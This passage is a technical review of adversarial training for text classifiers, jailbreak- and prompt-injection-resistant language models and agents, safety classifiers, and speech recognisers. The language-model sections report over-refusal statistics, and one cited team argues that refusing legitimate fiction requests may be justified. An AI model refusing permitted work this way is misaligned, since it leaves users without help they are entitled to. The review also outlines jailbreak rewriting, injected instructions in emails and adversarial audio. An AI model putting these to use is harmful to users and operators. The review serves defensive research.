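| Method | Model | Test | Without perturbation | With perturbation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single-step training | LSTM | IMDB | 92.6% | 93.8% |
| FreeLB | BERT-base | GLUE score | 78.3 | 79.4 |
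| FreeLB | RoBERTa-large | GLUE score | 88.5 | 88.8 |
| SMART | BERT-base | MNLI | 84.5% | 85.6% |
| SMART | BERT-base | RTE | 63.5% | 71.2% |
| ALUM | BERT-base | MNLI | 85.0% | 85.8% |

Liu and colleagues controlled for computing time most carefully, in their tests of ALUM. They compared their model with a BERT they had pretrained for 1.6 million steps instead of 1 million, to make up for the slower adversarial steps. Without the extra steps, the baseline scored 84.5%, so longer training accounted for more than a third of ALUM's apparent gain over it. They also continued pretraining RoBERTa-large, which had already been trained on far more text. Ordinary continued training left its MNLI accuracy at about 90.2%, while ALUM raised it to 90.9%.

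None of the three transformer papers shows that these models resist word substitutions. Zhu and colleagues measured robustness only as the largest increase in loss that PGD could cause by perturbing the word vectors. On CoLA, a test of grammatical judgement, FreeLB cut the median increase from 0.00061 to 0.00014, measured only on sentences that every compared model had classified correctly. The other two papers, by Jiang and colleagues and by Liu and colleagues, used fixed sets of difficult examples. One set, ANLI, contains inference questions that people wrote to fool earlier models, and ALUM raised RoBERTa-large's test accuracy on it from 49.7% to 57.0%. But fixed sets don't measure how well a new model withstands an attacker who searches for its particular mistakes.

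### Testing the same models with word substitutions

Altinisik and colleagues trained BERT on IMDB and MR in eight ways and attacked each model with TextFooler, A2T, BAE and PSO, which all replace words. The table averages attack success over the four attacks. Besides the vector methods, it includes three kinds of training on substituted words and two kinds of data augmentation, SSMBA and back-translation, that don't target the model's weaknesses. SSMBA hides words and fills them in with a language model, and back-translation translates a text into another language and back.

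| Training | IMDB, clean | IMDB, attack success | MR, clean | MR, attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 93.49% | 63.8% | 85.27% | 62.0% |
| PGD-AT (vectors) | 93.80% | 66.2% | 86.59% | 60.5% |
| LDS (vectors) | 93.24% | 71.4% | 86.49% | 61.5% |
| A2T (words) | 92.59% | 59.5% | 83.58% | 56.1% |
| A2T-MLM (words) | 92.70% | 49.2% | 83.90% | 57.2% |
| BERT-Attack (words) | 92.63% | 52.6% | 84.61% | 56.1% |
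| SSMBA | 93.49% | 61.0% | 85.24% | 60.3% |
| Back-translation | 93.44% | 41.6% | 84.96% | 56.5% |

PGD-AT had the highest clean accuracy on both datasets but almost no effect on average attack success, which rose by 2.4 points on IMDB and fell by 1.5 on MR. Training on substituted words lowered attack success on both datasets but also lowered clean accuracy by 0.7 to 1.7 points. These results suggest a modest trade-off, which back-translation largely avoided. It produced the most robust model on IMDB while losing only 0.05 points of clean accuracy, and on MR it was nearly as robust as the best of the other methods while losing 0.31.

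The averages hide large differences between attacks. Each cell below gives the attack success rate after standard training and then after PGD-AT.

| Attack | IMDB | MR |
|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 80.6% → 94.7% | 82.1% → 87.8% |
| PSO | 46.4% → 66.2% | 79.8% → 80.7% |
| BAE | 68.8% → 61.0% | 52.1% → 52.9% |
| A2T | 59.5% → 43.0% | 33.8% → 20.9% |

Assuming these rates count only texts that the model classified correctly before the attack, accuracy under TextFooler on IMDB fell from about 18% to 5%. PGD-AT resisted the A2T attack better than A2T training did. A2T was also the only attack that PGD-AT weakened on both datasets, and it is the only one of the four that uses gradients to choose which words to replace first. PGD-AT flattens the loss around each vector, so it may have made the gradients less useful for choosing words without making the classifier much harder to fool. If A2T had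 been the only attack tested, PGD-AT would have appeared to improve both accuracy and robustness.

Altinisik and colleagues also tested the classifiers on Yelp business reviews, which they had not seen in training. PGD-AT raised accuracy on Yelp by 0.9 points for classifiers trained on IMDB and by 1.1 points for those trained on MR. A2T lowered it by 1.3 and 3.4 points, respectively. LDS raised it by 0.9 points for classifiers trained on IMDB but lowered it by 5.3 points for those trained on MR, even though it had improved accuracy on MR itself.

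To explain the gains, the researchers looked for more specialised units inside the network. They trained separate BERT models to label parts of speech, found the units most associated with each label, and checked which words activated those units most. With PGD-AT, 48 of 73 such words had the expected label, compared with 33 of 71 for standard training. For past-tense verbs, however, matches fell from five out of five with standard training to none with PGD-AT. A simple classifier using only the ten highest-ranked units scored 35.3% with PGD-AT and 34.2% with standard training. These part-of-speech results are weak evidence about why a sentiment classifier would improve.

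### The disagreement over A2T

Yoo and Qi found that A2T raised BERT's clean accuracy by 0.52 points on IMDB and 0.21 on MR. Altinisik and colleagues later found that it lowered clean accuracy by 0.90 points on IMDB and 1.69 on MR.

The later models were less robust as well as less accurate, so a trade-off does not explain why these results differ. The training itself seems to have gone less well in the later experiments. After A2T training, the A2T attack succeeded on 51.1% of IMDB reviews in those experiments, compared with 12.7% in Yoo and Qi's. On MR, the figures were 27.6% and 13.2%.

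The two groups may also have used different versions of the A2T attack. Against ordinary BERT, A2T succeeded 59.5% of the time on IMDB for Altinisik and colleagues but 42.9% for Yoo and Qi, while their figures for the PSO attack differed by less than three points. Looser limits on how much a substitution can change the meaning would make A2T succeed more often and would also put more mislabelled texts into the training set. Altinisik and colleagues attribute the loss of accuracy to substitutions that change the meaning, but they say they used the published settings, so looser limits remain a guess.

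Model size is unlikely to explain the conflict. Altinisik and colleagues refer to "BERT-small" when discussing the limitations of their work, but they label the model "BERT_B" in some results. Its ordinary accuracy is within half a point of that of Yoo and Qi's BERT on both datasets. Yoo and Qi also found gains on IMDB and MR with RoBERTa. Neither team tested a model as large as those now common.

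Some of the differences could be due to chance. Yoo and Qi averaged three runs, whereas Altinisik and colleagues report neither the number of runs nor their spread. The PGD-AT gain of 0.31 points on IMDB is about 78 reviews out of 25,000. On MR, the gain of 1.32 points would be about 13 reviews in a test set of 1,000, the size Yoo and Qi used. When Zhu and colleagues trained RoBERTa five times in the ordinary way on SST-2, another sentiment task, accuracy varied with a standard deviation of 0.3 points, so a gain of that size in a single comparison is weak evidence. The earlier work gives stronger evidence that vector perturbations can help, because FreeLB's median score over five runs beat that of ordinary RoBERTa-large on all eight GLUE tasks tested.

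### Regularisation or robustness

A simple regression shows why perturbing vectors might improve clean accuracy without providing much robustness. Altinisik and colleagues analyse a model that predicts θx from a single input x. The smoothness penalty for a perturbation δ is then (θ(x + δ) − θx)², which is θ²δ². With many inputs and a Euclidean budget of ε, the worst case is

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_2\le\varepsilon}\big(\theta^\top(x+\delta)-\theta^\top x\big)^2=\varepsilon^2\|\theta\|_2^2$$

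This is the penalty in ridge regression, a standard method for reducing overfitting by keeping weights small. In this case, training for a little robustness is equivalent to regularising the model.

The same penalty can improve accuracy when data are scarce and reduce it when data are plentiful. Suppose the true slope is 1, the squared inputs average 1, and the noise in each answer has variance 1. The penalty divides the ordinary estimate of the slope by 1 + ε². With 10 examples and ε² = 0.1, the expected squared error in the slope falls from 0.100 to 0.091. With 1,000 examples, the same penalty raises it from 0.001 to 0.009. Tsipras and colleagues saw the same reversal in images, where adversarial training helped only when the training set was small.

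The SMART results partly fit this account. The gain was 7.7 points on RTE but 1.1 on MNLI, which has more than 150 times as many training examples. Jiang and colleagues also removed each of the two penalties in turn. On RTE, SMART scored 70.8% without the perturbation penalty and 71.2% with only that penalty, the same as with both. Almost any restraint on the training seems to have been enough there. On MNLI, however, the perturbation penalty supplied most of the gain. SMART scored 85.4% with that penalty alone and 84.8% with only the other one. ALUM's gains are also hard to attribute to a small dataset, since they appeared after pretraining on 13 gigabytes of text. Liu and colleagues suggest instead that vector perturbations may stay closer to natural inputs than pixel changes do.

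The budgets in these experiments were also far smaller than the change from replacing a word. In one check, Zhu and colleagues let PGD change a text's concatenated word vectors by 1% of their length. For a sentence of 25 words whose vectors each have length 1, the concatenated length is 5 and the budget is 0.05. Swapping one word for a close synonym, with a cosine similarity of 0.8, moves its vector by 0.63, about 13 times the budget. Zhu and colleagues' claim that an attacker who perturbs vectors is "strictly stronger" than one who edits text holds only if the budget is large enough to include the edits.

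These classifiers gained little robustness to word substitutions, so their gains in clean accuracy are not evidence against a trade-off between the two. When the perturbation set includes whole synonyms, clean accuracy can fall, as it did with ASCC. The main evidence against a trade-off is Bouri and Saoud's growth bound matrix, which also limits how much the output changes when word vectors change but reportedly did not reduce BERT's accuracy.

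Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026), in *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, applied similar training to models that score texts instead of classifying them. These were retrievers and rerankers, which find and order passages for a search query, and reward models, which grade a chatbot's answers. They report that one-step vector perturbation can improve ordinary performance in these roles too. But they chose the perturbation sizes by measuring loss on clean held-out data, and kept only those that gave a lower loss than standard training. Their experiments therefore confirm that a mild perturbation can help, but don't show how much a larger one would hurt ordinary performance. They also found that resistance to perturbed vectors gave little protection when an attacker inserted whole sentences into a text. For language models that generate text, they describe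 earlier work in which similar training often improved robustness but made the models less useful.

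## Language models trained to resist jailbreaks and injected instructions

A single accuracy figure can show how much robust training harms a text classifier, because a classifier only outputs a label. A model that writes answers or uses tools can get worse in several ways. It may lose general capability, such as the ability to solve mathematics problems. It may refuse more harmless requests, which is called over-refusal. If it works as an agent, with access to email or a bank account, it may also complete fewer of its users' tasks, which lowers its benign utility. A defence can make a model much worse in one of these ways and barely affect it in another.

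### When refusal is the right response

Refusing is a correct response to a jailbreak, because the user is the attacker and wants something harmful. With an injected instruction, the user is honest, and the attacker has planted a command in something the agent reads. Suppose a user asks an agent to pay the invoices in her inbox, and one email tells it to send money to a stranger. The agent should ignore that command and pay the invoices. If it stops when it reads the command, the attack fails but the invoices remain unpaid. *PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) therefore reports the share of user tasks that an agent completes under attack, as well as its attack success rate and benign utility.

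An image classifier's robust accuracy can't exceed its clean accuracy, but no such limit applies to jailbreak defences. Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026) point out in *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs* that these defences have a different goal, which is to prevent harmful output whatever the prompt, even if the attacker changes the prompt's meaning. Researchers therefore measure robustness on harmful requests and usefulness on harmless ones.

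### Continuous adversarial training

Searching for real jailbreak prompts during training is slow. Xhonneux, Sordoni and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, perturb the vectors that represent words instead, as researchers had already done with classifiers. *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory* (2026) describes adversarial training for language models as minimising the sum of an adversarial loss, which teaches the model to respond harmlessly under attack, and a utility loss, which preserves its ordinary abilities. In the version that Hu and colleagues use, the sum is

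$$\mathbb E_{x,y}\Big[\max_{\delta}\;\log p_\theta(y|x+\delta)-\log p_\theta(r|x+\delta)\Big]+\lambda\,\mathbb E_{x'}\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(p_{\theta_0}(\cdot|x')\,\big\|\,p_\theta(\cdot|x')\big)\Big]$$

Here x is a harmful request, y is a harmful answer, r is a refusal, x′ is a harmless prompt, and θ₀ is the model's original weights. The attack searches for a perturbation δ that makes the harmful answer more likely and the refusal less likely. If the harmful answer then has probability 0.5 and the refusal 0.1, the first bracket equals ln(0.5/0.1) = 1.61. If training changes these probabilities to 0.01 and 0.9, the bracket falls to −4.50. The second term penalises changes in how the model continues harmless prompts, which Hu and colleagues took from UltraChat, a large collection of ordinary conversations. The weight λ sets the trade-off between avoiding those changes and gaining robustness.

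Hu and colleagues limited only the number of attack steps, not the size of δ, so the vectors can move much further than in the classifier experiments. In those experiments, small budgets acted mainly as regularisation.

Models trained this way often still comply when someone translates a harmful request or rewrites it in the past tense. Hu and colleagues blame training sets that are too small and uniform, citing Schmidt and colleagues' proof that robust learning can require more data. Their remedy, distributional adversarial training, uses a diffusion language model, which can fill in any missing part of a text. Given a harmful answer, the model generates prompts that could have led to it. For each of 100 harmful behaviours, Hu and colleagues generated 1,000 prompts, kept the 16 most effective and perturbed their vectors as before.

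### Self-distillation

Akhondzadeh, Zargarbashi and Bojchevski (2026), in *Adversarial Self-Distillation*, changed the response that the model learns instead of the prompts. Earlier methods train the model to produce a fixed refusal, which gives it little guidance once an attacker has got it to begin a compliant answer. In self-distillation, a student model answers the attacked prompt in its own words. A teacher, which is a frozen copy of the same model, sees only the original harmful request and would normally refuse it. At each word of the student's answer, training compares the student's probabilities for the next word, p, with the teacher's, q, and reduces

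$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)=\sum_v p(v)\log\frac{p(v)}{q(v)}$$

Suppose only two continuations are possible, one compliant and one refusing. If the student gives them probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 and the teacher gives 0.1 and 0.9, the loss is 1.36, and it falls to zero when the student matches the teacher. This part of the training uses only answers that a judge model rates as harmful. A second part, the benign anchor, gives the student and teacher the same harmless prompt and penalises the student for departing from the teacher's response.

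Akhondzadeh and colleagues ran the same tests on their own models and several earlier ones. In the table, attack success is the share of 100 harmful behaviours that at least one of several attacks elicited. MMLU is a multiple-choice test covering many academic subjects, and XSTest contains 250 harmless questions that look similar to harmful ones. Latent adversarial training perturbs the model's internal activations, and circuit breakers disrupt the activations that lead to harmful answers.

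| Model and training | Attack success | MMLU accuracy | XSTest questions answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B, undefended | 100% | 78.9% | 84.0% |
| Distributional | 44% | 77.3% | 50.0% |
| Self-distillation | 14% | 78.2% | 31.2% |
| Distributional, then self-distillation | 1% | 75.5% | 35.2% |
| Llama-3-8B, undefended | 100% | 63.8% | 80.0% |
| Distributional | 47% | 63.1% | 42.4% |
| Latent | 96% | 61.9% | 52.8% |
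| Circuit breakers | 98% | 63.6% | 79.2% |
| Self-distillation | 8% | 63.3% | 44.0% |

MMLU accuracy fell by at most 3.4 points. On XSTest, every defence except circuit breakers lowered the share of questions answered by 27 to 53 points. A researcher who measured only MMLU would miss this drop, probably because a multiple-choice test gives a model little opportunity to refuse.

Circuit breakers appear to avoid this trade-off, but at least one attack still succeeded on 98 of the 100 behaviours. If Akhondzadeh and colleagues had used only the gradient-based attack GCG, circuit breakers would have appeared to lower attack success from 59% to zero, with only two fewer XSTest questions answered. Weak attacks similarly make image defences seem robust without a loss of accuracy.

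The methods also differ in how much robustness they gain for a given loss. Latent adversarial training lowered the XSTest score by 27 points and still left 96 behaviours vulnerable. On Llama, self-distillation produced a far more robust model than distributional training did, and that model answered slightly more harmless questions. On Qwen, the self-distilled model was also more robust, but it refused many more harmless questions. The harmless prompts used in training may explain this difference. Half of Llama's 1,000 were safe requests that resembled harmful ones, while Qwen's were all ordinary conversation. The two runs also differed in the number of training rounds and in the teacher's instructions, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of the prompts.

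A more direct test supports the importance of harmless examples. After one round of self-distillation, Llama answered 75.6% of XSTest questions when training included harmless examples (the benign anchor) and none when it didn't. After fine-tuning on fixed refusals, it answered 40.4% with the anchor and 1.2% without it. Without harmless examples, nothing in the training penalises a model for refusing everything. But even with the anchor, Llama answered fewer questions as training continued. In the main Llama experiment, the model answered most XSTest questions after the first round, but was still vulnerable on almost every behaviour. By the seventh round, it answered only 44% of the questions.

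The XSTest scores also combine different kinds of failure. The Qwen model with distributional training flatly refused 112 questions, always with the same sentence. The self-distilled Qwen model flatly refused only one but gave 169 indirect refusals, some of which contained useful information. In one case it called terminating a Python process inappropriate, then gave the commands to do it.

### Which harmless requests models refuse

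*CHASE* (Markasserithodi, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) trained a defender, Llama-3.1-8B, against natural-language attacks. An attacking model learned to rewrite harmful requests without seeing any known jailbreaks. Its reward was the product of two scores, one for getting past the defender and one for still obtaining what the original request asked for, so it earned nothing by making a request harmless. The defender then learned to refuse the successful rewrites through reinforcement learning on harmful requests, followed by fine-tuning on its best refusals and on helpful answers to ordinary prompts.

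After one round, the mean harmfulness score of the defender's answers under five other types of attack fell from 0.479 to 0.272 on a scale from 0 to 1. The defender refused none of 100 ordinary prompts from Alpaca, the dataset that also supplied its helpful training examples, but it answered only 44.4% of the safe questions in XSTest. The table compares its refusals with those of the Qwen models that Akhondzadeh and colleagues tested. Each category has 25 questions.

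| Type of harmless question | Qwen, undefended | Qwen, distributional | Qwen, self-distilled | CHASE defender |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe contexts, such as games and fiction | 12% | 88% | 92% | 92% |
| Privacy of fictional characters | 72% | 88% | 84% | 84% |
| Figurative language | 4% | 28% | 64% | 76% |
| Safe targets | 4% | 36% | 80% | 72% |
| Nonsense group, real discrimination | 40% | 60% | 84% | 60% |
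| Homonyms | 8% | 20% | 68% | 56% |
| Real group, nonsense discrimination | 12% | 32% | 56% | 56% |
| Historical events | 0% | 56% | 44% | 32% |
| Definitions | 0% | 76% | 92% | 24% |
| Privacy of public figures | 8% | 8% | 16% | 4% |

A safe target is something a violent-sounding action can't seriously harm, such as a piñata someone wants to smash. A homonym has a harmless second meaning, as when a programmer wants to "kill" a process.

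Markasserithodi and colleagues argue that the defender's pattern of refusals makes sense. They cite a survey in which 98% of jailbreaks found in public use involved some form of pretending, and their attacker also learned to use fictional settings. A defender that is more likely to refuse fictional requests can block many of these attacks, and they think this may justify refusing some legitimate requests too.

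This explains only some of the refusals. The two defended Qwen models refused almost as many questions about games and fiction, although their training used different attacks. Undefended Qwen already refused 72% of questions about the privacy of fictional characters, so training may have added little in that category. Markasserithodi and colleagues give no XSTest score for undefended Llama-3.1-8B, so the size of the increase is uncertain. The defender also refused more than half of the homonym questions, most of which don't involve fiction, so it seems to react to alarming words as well as to fictional settings.

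The refusals probably come from shortcuts that training encourages. People can easily tell these questions from harmful ones, so a model shouldn't have to refuse both. Refusing every request with a fictional setting blocks harmful requests disguised as fiction, and training does little to teach a finer distinction unless it includes enough harmless fiction. CHASE's fine-tuning data contained two refusals for every helpful answer, although the paper describes the ratio as one to one, and the helpful answers were to ordinary prompts.

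CHASE also reduced general capability. The model's score on MT-Bench, where a judge model rates conversations out of 10, fell from 7.42 to 5.50. Most of the drop was in mathematics, science and the humanities, while coding and information extraction changed little. Part of the drop may come from the fine-tuning data, since Alpaca's answers are mostly short. A control model trained only on those answers would show how much of the drop is due to learning to refuse. Two more rounds of CHASE lowered the mean harmfulness score to 0.115, but the declines reported here are for the first round.

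### Training a model to correct its own reasoning

In *AdvChain*, Zhu, Wu and colleagues (2025) included examples of unnecessary refusal in the training data for reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering. A small early mistake can grow as the reasoning continues. For example, a model may begin by analysing a harmless request helpfully, then express a doubt about safety, and build on that doubt until it refuses.

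AdvChain trains models to correct such mistakes. In 800 of its 1,000 training examples, the model begins to justify a harmful request, recognises the error and refuses. In the other 200, it begins to refuse a harmless request, recognises that the request is safe and answers it. The table gives results for two models before and after this training. The jailbreak prompts and one of the two sets of harmless requests come from WildJailbreak.

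| Measure | DeepSeek-R1-7B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|
| Attack success, WildJailbreak | 26.0% → 9.0% | 24.8% → 10.7% |
| Harmless requests refused, XSTest | 16.8% → 18.0% | 10.8% → 12.5% |
| Harmless requests refused, WildJailbreak | 10.4% → 12.7% | 16.0% → 18.0% |
| Mathematics, Math-500 | 92.8% → 93.4% | 97.0% → 96.2% |
| Mathematics, AIME 2024 | 51.3% → 49.3% | 71.4% → 69.5% |
| Programming, LiveCodeBench | 37.6% → 36.5% | 53.0% → 52.4% |

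Over-refusal rose by 1 to 2 points. Five of the six capability scores fell, but by no more than 2 points. AIME 2024 has 30 problems, so a fall of that size is less than one problem. These drawbacks are far smaller than those of most other defences. RealSafe-R1, a safety-trained version of DeepSeek-R1-7B, had a lower attack success rate on WildJailbreak (4.8%) but refused 66.4% of XSTest's safe questions.

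The comparison with CHASE and self-distillation is less favourable than it looks. Zhu and colleagues detected refusals by searching for set phrases, which could miss the indirect refusals common in self-distilled Qwen. They also used fixed collections of attacks. Even their test with manipulated reasoning, which they call adaptive, used passages prepared in advance from another model's answers. An attacker who searched for AdvChain's weaknesses might succeed more often.

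AdvChain's results still suggest that the balance of training data matters. With the total fixed at 1,000 examples, raising the proportion that corrected unnecessary refusals reduced over-refusal but made attacks succeed more often. AdvChain therefore still involved a trade-off at that amount of data, although its overall downside was small.

### Agents that must ignore an instruction

Training an agent to ignore injected instructions can reduce its accuracy much more. He et al. collected attacks from two existing systems, RL-Hammer and PISmith, which use reinforcement learning to generate injected instructions. They then trained Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B on each collection in two ways.

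In supervised training, the agent learns to copy the actions that the original model took when the data contained no attack. In reinforcement learning, it attempts the task itself and receives the reward

$$r=U(1-A)$$

where U is 1 if it completes the user's task and 0 otherwise, and A is 1 if it carries out the attacker's instruction. Both kinds of training also included clean tasks to preserve utility. He and colleagues later repeated the experiment with attacks from their own system, PIPETTE, which rewards the attacking model for finding new strategies instead of rewording old ones.

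The table gives benign utility on 97 clean tasks from AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents handle email, travel, banking and workplace messages. The number after the slash is the highest success rate among three attacks the agent had not seen in training, measured on 40 tasks.

| Training | Source of attacks | Qwen3-4B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 61.86% | 40.21% |
| Supervised | RL-Hammer | 49.48% / 15.0% | 15.46% / 15.0% |
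| Supervised | PISmith | 53.61% / 12.5% | 16.49% / 20.0% |
| Supervised | PIPETTE | 58.76% / 2.5% | 29.90% / 5.0% |
| Reinforcement learning | RL-Hammer | 54.64% / 27.5% | 29.90% / 25.0% |
| Reinforcement learning | PISmith | 60.82% / 47.5% | 25.77% / 27.5% |
| Reinforcement learning | PIPETTE | 59.79% / 20.0% | 35.05% / 10.0% |

Supervised training on RL-Hammer's attacks reduced the number of tasks completed from 39 to 15 for Llama and from 60 to 48 for Qwen. Reinforcement learning preserved more utility than supervised training with every set of attacks but gave less robustness, which suggests a trade-off. The losses with RL-Hammer's attacks were larger than that level of robustness required, because replacing them with PIPETTE's attacks improved both utility and robustness for both models under both kinds of training. PIPETTE's collection was larger as well as more varied, so variety may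 not explain all of its advantage.

He and colleagues suggest that supervised agents learn to stop whenever they read something that sounds like a command. The recorded actions they train on show the correct path but not how to recover after leaving it. Reinforcement learning gives feedback on the agent's own actions, but the reward is zero whether the agent obeys the attacker or ignores the attacker but stops too early. The reward also doesn't show which of the agent's many steps caused the failure.

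The full PIPETTE method adds two things to reinforcement learning. Before acting, the agent checks whether the latest data contain an instruction and whether each planned action serves the user's request. Training also rewards individual words, or parts of words, according to

$$\log\frac{\pi(w\mid\text{told to ignore the injection})}{\pi(w\mid\text{told to obey it})}$$

where π is the probability that the agent gives to the word w. If the probability is 0.6 when the agent is told to ignore the injected instruction and 0.2 when it is told to obey, the term is ln 3 = 1.10, which encourages that word. The agent needs these hints only during training. In tests on Qwen, benign utility was 59.79% with the simple reward, 60.82% with the added checks and 64.95% with both additions.

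PIPETTE kept benign utility close to the undefended level on all four models tested.

| Model | Undefended | Earlier trained defence | PIPETTE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 61.86% | – | 64.95% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 40.21% | 29.90% (Meta-SecAlign) | 41.24% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 93.81% | 84.54% (SecOPD) | 92.78% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 50.52% | – | 49.48% |

Each task counts for about one percentage point, so PIPETTE's agents completed between one task fewer and three tasks more than the undefended models. This is evidence against a large loss, but not evidence of a gain. The training could also have masked a loss, because it included clean tasks from AgentDyn, which extends AgentDojo and shares some of its tools. A fairer baseline would be an agent trained on the same clean tasks without attacks.

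PIPETTE made the agents much more robust. He et al. ran two searches that revised each attack up to about 250 times in response to the agent's behaviour. The attacks succeeded on 7.5% to 92.5% of tasks with the three undefended models, and on 0% to 10% with PIPETTE. The searches used a small attacking model and no instructions specific to PIPETTE, so a stronger attacker might succeed more often. Under these attacks, Qwen3.6-27B also completed the user's task less often with PIPETTE (87.5% and 90% of the time) than without it (97.5%).

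### Filters outside the model

A separate filter leaves the model's weights unchanged but can still make the whole system less useful. He et al. tested PromptGuard and PIGuard, two classifiers that screen what an agent reads and discard any text they flag. With either filter, Qwen3-4B had a benign utility of 63.92%, slightly above the undefended 61.86%, but Llama-3.1-8B's fell from 40.21% to 31.96% with PromptGuard and 35.05% with PIGuard. Attacks can lower utility further, because a discarded email may contain information the agent needs. Under five fixed attacks, Qwen3-4B completed an average of 25.5% of user tasks with PromptGuard and 33.8% with PIGuard, compared with 44.5% undefended and 57.9% with PIPETTE.

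Blocking a whole exchange is less of a problem with jailbreaks, because refusal is the right response to them. Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, developed classifiers to block them. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that these raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points on 5,000 randomly chosen real conversations, or about 19 more refusals. Running the classifiers increased the computation needed to produce the model's answers by 23.7%.

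*Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes the latest version, which monitors every exchange with a simple probe that needs little computation and uses a separate language model as a second stage. It refused 0.05% of production traffic. People who tried to break it found about one high-risk vulnerability per 200,000 queries. Its computing overhead was 3.5%, measured relative to the previous generation of the system, so this figure isn't directly comparable with the earlier 23.7%.

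These refusal rates are far below the 50% to 70% that some adversarially trained models reach on XSTest, but ordinary traffic contains few requests that sound dangerous. If one request in 1,000 resembled an XSTest question and a model refused half of those, it would refuse 0.05% of all traffic, the same rate as Anthropic's latest system. The CHASE defender, for example, refused none of the 100 Alpaca prompts but more than half of XSTest. A low refusal rate in ordinary traffic means that most users will rarely notice the filter, but it doesn't measure how often the filter blocks a novelist, a historian or a chemist whose harmless questions resemble harmful ones.

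## Speech recognisers trained or modified to resist adversarial audio

In experiments from 2018 and 2020, adversarial training seemed to make speech recognisers more accurate on ordinary recordings. In a larger set of experiments from 2026, it made them less accurate every time. Recording quality partly explains the difference, because adversarial training mostly helped with noisy or distorted speech and mostly hurt with better recordings.

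### Attacking a whole transcript

Whisper, a multilingual recogniser from OpenAI, writes a transcript one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. An attacker looks for noise δ that raises the loss summed over the whole correct transcript:

$$L(x+\delta,y)=-\sum_t \ln p\big(y_t\mid y_1,\dots,y_{t-1},\,x+\delta\big)$$

Here x is the waveform and y_t is the t-th token. Suppose the correct transcript is "lights off", and the model gives "lights" a probability of 0.9 and then "off" a probability of 0.8. The loss is −ln(0.9 × 0.8) = 0.33. If the noise lowers these probabilities to 0.3 and 0.4, the loss rises to 2.12.

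Two other recognisers, wav2vec2 and MMS, label each short slice of audio with a letter or a blank. Merging repeated letters and then deleting the blanks gives the transcript, so different label sequences can produce the same text. Their loss, known as CTC, is the negative logarithm of the total probability of all sequences that produce the correct text. Suppose a recording has two slices, the correct transcript is "a", and the model assigns a probability of 0.6 to "a" and 0.4 to a blank in each slice. Every sequence except two blanks produces "a", so the total probability is 1 − 0.4² = 0.84 and the loss is 0.17. If noise lowers the probability of "a" to 0.2 and raises that of a blank to 0.8 in both slices, the loss rises to 1.02.

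Both losses have a gradient for every audio sample, so an attacker can use PGD much as with images. Nafez and colleagues add momentum, which carries part of each step's direction over to the next:

$$m\leftarrow 0.9\,m+\frac{g}{\|g\|_1},\qquad \delta\leftarrow \mathrm{clamp}\big(\delta+\alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}(m),\,-\varepsilon,\,\varepsilon\big)$$

Here g is the gradient of the loss with respect to the noise, α is the step size, and the clamp cuts back any change larger than ε.

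The budget ε comes from their 27-decibel limit on the signal-to-noise ratio, which compares the power of the speech with that of the noise:

$$\mathrm{SNR}=10\log_{10}\frac{P(x)}{P(\delta)}$$

At 27 decibels, the speech has about 500 times the power of the noise. By their measurements, listeners may notice a faint hiss in pauses but can still understand the words. They trained the models with a looser limit of 22 decibels, which allows about three times as much noise power. The models therefore learned to resist larger changes than the tests contained, which may have raised their error on clean speech more than necessary.

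Such an attack is untargeted, because any wrong transcript counts as a success. A targeted attack tries to produce a particular phrase, such as a command to buy something. Researchers often score it by comparing the output with the attacker's phrase, so a high error rate means the attack failed, though the transcript may still be wrong.

### Early gains on noisy speech

In *Training Augmentation with Adversarial Examples for Robust Speech Recognition*, Sun, Yeh and colleagues (2018) aimed to make a recogniser cope better with natural noise. They perturbed the network's acoustic input features, which summarise the energy in different frequency bands, rather than the waveform. They used a single gradient step to move each feature up or down by the same amount. After each update on ordinary speech, they also trained the network on the altered version.

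Their main test, Aurora-4, consists of sentences read from the *Wall Street Journal*, with four combinations of noise and microphone. The recordings contain no adversarial perturbations, so results on all four combinations count as clean performance. The table gives word error rates. In teacher–student training, a network that receives noisy speech learns partly by matching the predictions of another network that receives the same speech without noise.

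| Training | Quiet | Noise | Different microphone | Both | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 3.21% | 6.08% | 6.41% | 18.11% | 11.05% |
| Adversarial | 3.51% | 5.84% | 5.79% | 14.75% | 9.49% |
| Teacher–student | 2.86% | 5.49% | 5.25% | 15.80% | 9.70% |
| Teacher–student, adversarial | 3.08% | 5.42% | 4.89% | 13.09% | 8.50% |
| Teacher–student, random changes | 3.62% | 5.69% | 5.60% | 14.89% | 9.48% |

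Accuracy on quiet speech fell, but the average improved because only 330 of the 4,620 test recordings are quiet. The error rate on those recordings rose by only 0.30 points, or about 16 more errors if the sentences average 16 words.

The random changes, which moved each feature by the same amount as the adversarial changes but in a random direction, raised the error rate on quiet speech even more. The harm therefore doesn't seem to depend on finding the most damaging direction, and may come from training on features that real speech rarely produces. Direction did matter for the hardest recordings, where adversarial changes lowered the error rate by 2.7 points and random changes by only 0.9.

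Sun and colleagues also found gains on CHiME-4, a collection of recordings made on a tablet in buses, cafés, pedestrian areas and streets. Word error rate fell from 30.55% to 28.82% on real recordings and from 26.57% to 25.16% on simulated ones. But they chose the perturbation size that worked best on held-out ordinary speech, and they never attacked the trained models. As with text classifiers trained on slightly perturbed word vectors, these gains don't show that a robust recogniser can avoid losing accuracy.

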